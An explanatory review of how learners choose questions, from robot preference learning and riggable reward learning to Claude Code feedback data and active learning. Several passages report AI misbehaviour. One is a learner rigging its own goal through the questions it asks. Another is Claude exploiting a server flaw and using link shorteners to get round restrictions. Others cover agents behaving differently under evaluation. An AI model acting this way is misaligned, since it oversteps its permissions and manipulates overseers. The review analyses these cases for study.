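People also fail to convey things that matter to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright while the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or is too busy to think about it. The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

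Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways, with the robot either naming the feature it had neglected, giving no guidance, or first showing them what it had learned. Everyone knew all four goals of the task beforehand. The extra demonstrations improved the robot only when it had named the neglected feature. Its reward then rose by 2.1% of the range between the best and worst movements, whereas it fell by 1.8% without guidance and by 1.6% after people had watched the robot. People who watched it often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

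Most of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. A learner that asks a specific question knows what the answer is about, so once the robot had named a feature, it could assume that people were concentrating on that feature and use their demonstrations mainly to learn about it. When the researchers removed this assumption, reward fell by 1.7%, even though the robot had still named the feature. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

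Later in 2026, the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, because people had already struggled to demonstrate the neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations conveyed well and discards the rest. It assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. It then picks comparisons by information gain, which is now highest for the neglected features. Before the comparisons, it can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those.

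In simulations, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. The researchers compared the new method with a standard learner that also used information gain but kept its mistaken estimates, and so spent its early questions correcting them. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new method earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when a robot carrying a utensil past a stove hadn't learned how far to stay from a person or to avoid pointing the utensil at them.

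The researchers then tested the two changes with 12 people. The robot discarded its poor estimates, explained what it was unsure about, did both or did neither. Under each of these four arrangements, people answered ten comparisons when the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten when they had neglected a person nearby. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload. But people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

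The problem that person noticed also appeared in the simulations with one neglected feature, where explanations helped at first but performance declined as the questions continued. If the robot keeps telling people to consider only the laptop, it learns from their correct answers that distance from the laptop matters, but not how much to tilt the cup to keep that distance, so it ends up with the wrong balance between the two.

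The experiment with people also left out two difficulties. The researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so it never misdiagnosed the problem. They also told people what the robot should do and measured success against those goals, so nobody had to work out their own preferences.

This method finds features that people neglected, but not features missing from the robot's list, and it may even remove some from that list. In simulations for the earlier version, a language model first removed any feature that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, including unclear cases. This spares people pointless questions about a fork on the table. But it would also remove a feature that matters only to someone with unusual preferences, and the robot would never ask about it.

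### Questions that give people the wrong idea

A question also gives the person an impression of what the learner already knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The robot may learn most by asking the person to choose between a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and doesn't stack them. But because the robot offers to leave the dishes unstacked, the person concludes that it hasn't learned where they go.

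Their remedy is to choose the question *Q* with the highest value of

*IG*(*Q*) + λ · *b*(*Q*),

where *IG* is the information gain and *b* is how strongly the person will believe the truth about what the robot has learned. λ sets how much the second term counts. To estimate *b*, the robot assumes that people think it is unsure about features that differ between the options and sure about features that stay the same. For the dishes, it would compare a low movement with a high one and have both stack the dishes correctly. As the robot learns, *IG* shrinks towards zero, so later questions mostly show the person what it has learned.

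In simulations, the questions most informative to the robot showed people no more about what it knew than random questions did. The robot learned no faster from questions chosen only to show people what it knew than from random ones. With questions chosen for both purposes, the robot learned as fast as it did with the most informative ones, and people stayed well informed about what it knew.

Habibian and colleagues also ran two studies with ten people each. In the first, people rated the robot's final behaviour about equally under both methods but found the mixed questions easier to answer. In one task of the second study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 of the most informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of their three preferences. After 12 mixed questions, they could tell that it had learned two of them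 but not which cup to pick up.

In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It had typically learned their preferences after two to four questions. People who got the most informative questions answered all 12 without deciding to stop, while those who got mixed questions stopped after about six. The researchers didn't report how long people spent, but if the questions took equally long, the mixed ones halved the teaching time. A learner that chooses questions only for information gain may therefore waste the teacher's time by leaving her unsure when to stop.

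However, the robot can show people only the gaps it can detect. It could detect that it hadn't learned which cup to choose because it had a feature for that choice. An email assistant with no feature for travel plans would become confident about how long emails should be, and its drafts would reflect that confidence and lead its user to think it was ready.

Well-chosen questions can also reassure people too much, as happened in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where some people overlooked faulty recommendations. Questions may even change what people want. Li and colleagues checked for this but couldn't fully rule it out.

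### When a learner can influence its own goal

Unlike the learners discussed so far, a learner may have a reason to prefer one answer to another if it tries to score well on a reward function while still learning what that function is. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking earns 10 points if the goal is to be a banker, and medicine earns 1 point if the goal is to be a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother, because becoming a banker would earn more points.

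Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable. Learning is *unriggable* if the learner can't expect to push the result in any direction, which means that

Σ *P*(*h* | π) · E[*R* | *h*]

is the same for every policy π. Here *h* is a complete history of what the learner did and observed, and *R* is the reward function it ends up with. A stronger condition is that learning is *uninfluenceable*. The right reward function is then a fact about the world, and the learner's actions affect only what it finds out about that fact. If μ is a possible state of the world, this means that

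*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*).

Whether the child's learning meets these conditions depends on the parents:

| What the child believes about its parents | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| Its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" | No | No |

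In the middle case, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result in a chosen direction. But if the parents disagree, its goal still depends on whom it asked. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that an unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

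A learner with a riggable goal may do things that are bad by any standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it would end up with 9 points, compared with 1 if it asked its father. A learner may also avoid asking. In one of the researchers' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learner knew it. As long as it asked neither, its learning rule gave each career equal weight, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own standard and −0.1 by the correct one.

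The wording of a question can have the same effect as the choice of parent. Suppose the email assistant gives equal odds to its user wanting brief replies or detailed ones. If it asks neutrally, she states her real preference 90% of the time. Its belief that she wants brief replies then goes to 90% or 10%, which averages to 50%, so the assistant can't expect to push it either way. But suppose it asks, "Shall I keep replies brief to save you time?" She says yes 95% of the time if she wants brief replies and 40% of the time if she doesn't, so she says yes 67.5% of the time overall. If the assistant treats this as a neutral question, its average belief afterwards is

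0.675 × 0.9 + 0.325 × 0.1 = 0.64.

An assistant that scores better when the goal is brevity could learn to ask the leading question. If it accounted for how the wording affects the answer, its belief would rise only to 70% after a yes and fall to 8% after a no, and the average would be 50% again. Treating answers as evidence about a fixed preference therefore prevents rigging only if the learner correctly models how its questions affect the answers.

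Armstrong and colleagues show that defining the goal in terms of what would have happened under a fixed policy can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare this to telling a learner to maximise the reward that people would have written down in an hour's time if they hadn't switched it on. The learner can still write its own note, but that gives it no information about what people would have written. The child's rule could be to do whatever its mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. Someone has to decide in advance that the mother's answer is the right one, and define what counts as asking her.

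### Questions from a learner with doubtful aims

A learner with aims of its own can steer its teaching without lying. Suppose an assistant has come to favour sending more emails than its user wants. Each morning it drafts two versions of an unnecessary email and asks her which is better. She answers honestly, and its record shows that it consults her every day. But both options involve sending the email, so her answers never count against sending it. If the assistant also chooses the form of feedback, it can ask only for comparisons and never invite her to comment in her own words.

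Designers can reduce this risk by taking the choice of questions away from the part of the system that benefits from the answers. They could fix a rule for selecting questions, draw some at random, or have a person write some. A random draw is somewhat less efficient, but it would sometimes produce the pair of drafts that a learner with a missing feature sees no point in asking about. It works only if the pool contains such a pair, so the learner shouldn't be the only one to fill the pool. Among these studies, only the simulations by Armstrong and colleagues tested a learner that had something to gain from particular answers, so the others don't show how well such measures would work.

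The teacher can also correct the learner without waiting for a question. The user can say "stop sending these" even if the assistant never asked about its emails. Her decision to speak up is also evidence of what she wants, by the logic of the meta-choice. But first she has to notice the problem, and the assistant influences what she sees. Its questions may have convinced her that it has learned her preferences. If she notices the problem, she may misdiagnose the cause, as people often did after watching the robot carry coffee. And the assistant may still misread the correction, for example by shortening the unnecessary emails instead of stopping them.

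A learner can still rig the learning process when the teacher is free to intervene. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, because the learner's behaviour can affect which modifications they make. An assistant that treats silence as approval could send its doubtful emails on days when the user is too busy to object. Fixing the process in advance would prevent this, but it would also stop her from adding anything she and the designer had forgotten. If she realises only after a month that she doesn't want clients to know when she is away, she needs some way to tell the assistant, and the assistant can then influence whether and how she does so.

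## How feedback is chosen in deployed systems

The company behind an AI product decides most of how people can teach it before they start using it. Unlike volunteers in an experiment, these users have their own work at stake, and companies can draw on records from hundreds of thousands of sessions. But companies rarely assign people at random to a system that asks questions or one that waits for comments, and they seldom measure how long people spend giving feedback. Their records show which arrangement people had, but usually not whether a different one would have been better.

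### What the company decides before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in among the sources of training data. To make the models helpful, honest and harmless, Anthropic used human feedback, training in selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by written principles. Some of those principles came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

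Paid workers typically give feedback by comparing answers, because the company has chosen that form. If both answers make the same mistake, a worker can't point it out unless the company has given her somewhere to write it. With Constitutional AI, the company is the teacher and gives written feedback, which a model can apply to any number of answers.

Users of an AI assistant can rate, rewrite or complain about any draft whenever they like, but the company that runs the assistant decides which buttons they see and whether their feedback is used in training. If a user copies a draft into another program and fixes it there, the assistant never receives the correction. Users who press the feedback buttons may also want different things from those who don't.

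### When a coding agent asks and when people interrupt

With AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages, either the agent or the user can decide when the user gives feedback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It divides each session into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

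In 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller, and Claude stopped to ask more often than they did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can partly tell when it is uncertain. The company adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often it asks.

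The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | She had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
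| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | She wanted to do the next step herself | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | She had changed the requirements | 5% |

Claude, the learner in this case, chose which form of feedback to request from real users, which hardly any of the experiments allowed. It asked most often for a comparison, and less often for an explanation or approval. About a third of the times it stopped to ask, it was for test results or access, which have little to do with the user's preferences. The user's answers also mainly affect the rest of the session, so they are closer to instructions for one job than to training.

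Better questions from Claude might have drawn out some of what people interrupted to say, such as missing context. They might not have revealed a change of requirements, because the person may not have known about it when Claude could have asked. An agent that took every interruption as disapproval would misread at least the 14% in which the person had enough help or wanted to take over. These shares are estimates, since Claude sorted the reasons and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations.

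### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file, so its designers have chosen both the form of this feedback and when people give it. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that people get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Hundreds of approvals may then be very weak evidence of what the person wants, although each one counts as feedback.

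Many people turn off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they seldom have to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

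That is plausible, but experience isn't the only difference between the two groups. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. They may have been more willing to let Claude work uninterrupted from the start, and people who disliked the product had probably stopped using it. Anthropic also notes that experienced people may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising.

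Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff interrupted Claude or otherwise intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. A more capable agent would need less help and also succeed more often, so these figures don't show that intervening less improved the results.

Counting by action instead of by session can reverse the pattern. In the Claude Code figures, both questions and interruptions increased with complexity. But when Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. These findings can both hold if complex tasks take many more actions. For example, if an agent asks one question in a simple task of five actions and four questions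 in a complex task of 100, it asks more questions on the complex task, but the person is involved in a much smaller share of its actions.

### Why the number of questions doesn't show their value

The published counts from Claude Code don't measure how much each answer or interruption improved the result, or how long people spent answering, interrupting and watching.

Suppose an agent asks ten questions that each take a minute to answer. Eight answers match what it would have done anyway, and the other two each save 15 minutes of repairs, so the questions save 20 minutes overall. The person also interrupts four times, at a minute each, and each interruption saves ten minutes of repairs. The interruptions save 36 minutes overall, so they seem more useful than the questions, though there were fewer of them. But if she spent 30 minutes watching the agent to catch those four mistakes, the interruptions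 saved only six minutes. The record would contain ten questions and four interruptions whether or not she spent that time watching.

A company could find out more by randomly varying how readily its agent asks questions, then measuring the quality of the finished work and the total time people spend on it, including watching the agent and fixing its mistakes. Random assignment would remove the differences between new and experienced users, and between easy and hard tasks, that make the existing counts difficult to interpret. The company could also record what the agent would have done without each answer.

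The results might still not carry over from programming to other work. People can test a program before they release it and can often undo a bad change, so it can be sensible to let a coding agent continue and interrupt it later. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and the company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An email assistant that can send its own drafts has more reason to ask first, because an interruption after it sends one would come too late. This holds even if its user prefers to supervise a coding agent by interrupting it.

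### When the agent should have stopped

An agent that decides when to ask can also decide not to ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on other organisations' systems that it shouldn't have. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. In most of these cases, Claude found a way around a restriction when it could have stopped. Some cases involved government websites, though Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal.

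Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the learner would ask only about what it was unsure of. Suppose an email assistant has to find a client's new phone number, and the only directory that lists it charges a fee. If the assistant treats the fee as a technical obstacle, it won't ask its user about it, and she can stop it only if she happens to be watching. Claude Code's tendency to ask more on difficult tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ask when it is about to overstep, since difficult tasks and forbidden shortcuts don't always occur together.

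Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites whether or not Claude recognises when to ask, but it also removes access that some evaluations might have used harmlessly.

A list of incidents can't show how often Claude fails to stop, because it leaves out the times Claude respected a restriction. Agents may also behave worse in evaluations than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly described what the evaluation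 was testing.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told an agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. If Claude is similar, incidents from evaluations may overstate how often it would ignore a restriction for a real user. This can't explain every incident, since some came from Anthropic's internal use. The finding also raises a problem for letting the learner decide when to ask, because an agent that has misunderstood what people want from it may misjudge whether it needs to check with them.

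### Active learning at Google

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google used active learning to train models that detect unsafe advertisements. Their example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. The process has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large number of ads.
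2. A program groups similar ads, handling those labelled clickbait separately from those labelled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. The program finds the most similar pairs of ads with different labels in those overlaps and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Part of the experts' answers train the model and the rest test it.
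5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The researchers compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. About 95% of the ads in the crowd's data were harmless. Two people who each labelled 95% of ads harmless at random would agree 90.5% of the time, and their kappa would be zero. The models scored:

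| Task | Size of model | Trained on 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model agreed with the experts much better after training on far fewer labels. The smaller model matched its earlier result with less than 0.5% as many labels. The reduction in these experiments was roughly 200- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang don't give detailed results.

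However, the process changed both which ads people labelled and who labelled them. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.8, while the crowd's labels agreed with theirs at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Better labels could therefore account for much of the improvement. To separate the two effects, Google would have needed experts to label a random set of ads as well. Training a model on only 450 crowd labels would also have helped, since the smaller model might have done just as well with those.

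The test may also have favoured the new process. The experts labelled only ads that the process had picked, so the test consisted of borderline cases much like those in the new training set. A model could do well on them and still miss clickbait that doesn't resemble any borderline case. If the model confidently labels a whole group of clickbait ads harmless, there is no overlap, so the process won't send them to an expert.

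Krause and Chang don't report how long the labelling took, but the process probably saved time. For the easier task, experts labelled about 650 ads for training and testing, and two experts judged each ad. If a crowd worker took ten seconds per label, 100,000 labels would take 278 hours. The experts would have needed nearly 13 minutes per judgement to take as long. Expert time may be much more expensive, though, and the total doesn't include the engineers' work in building the process.

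### Choosing which agent records to review

People may also have to review records of agents' actions, and there are usually too many to read. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could pick the most useful records to review. They took records of simulated household tasks and introduced faults, such as moving an object the agent needed or locking the fridge partway through. A program had to learn to identify which part of the system was affected, who or what was responsible, and how the fault arose.

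The program learned either from records it was uncertain about or from records drawn at random. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.65 with 300 uncertain records or 400 random ones. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each kind of fault, then averages over the kinds.) Unlike Google's comparison, this one changed only the selection and kept the labels equally good, so it is better evidence that selection itself helped. The benefit was much smaller than Google's and disappeared as the number of labelled records grew.

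Zuniga and colleagues call this a 25% reduction in the effort of checking records, but they counted records and didn't time anyone. A computer introduced the faults, so the correct labels were already available and nobody had to label anything. If the uncertain records took people a third longer to review than random ones, 300 of them would take as long as 400 random ones, and no time would be saved. That is quite possible, because Baldridge and Palmer found that clauses with uncertain program predictions were also longer and harder for people to label.

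Three people separately checked a sample of the records, marking each record's proposed label correct, incorrect or uncertain. They chose "correct" 98.1% of the time and never chose "incorrect". But the labels were already correct, so a careless reviewer who always clicked "correct" would have done at least as well as a careful one. The check therefore can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong label, which is what matters if they are getting tired of approving things.

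Developers may not be able to tell how much time active learning would save them. *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Most of those who had used active learning found it effective, and labelled data remained important to their work despite the abilities of large language models. But the survey found some of the same obstacles as one from over a decade earlier, including complicated setup, inadequate tools and the difficulty of estimating savings. Measuring the savings directly means labelling a random set for comparison, which takes up some of the time active learning is supposed to save.
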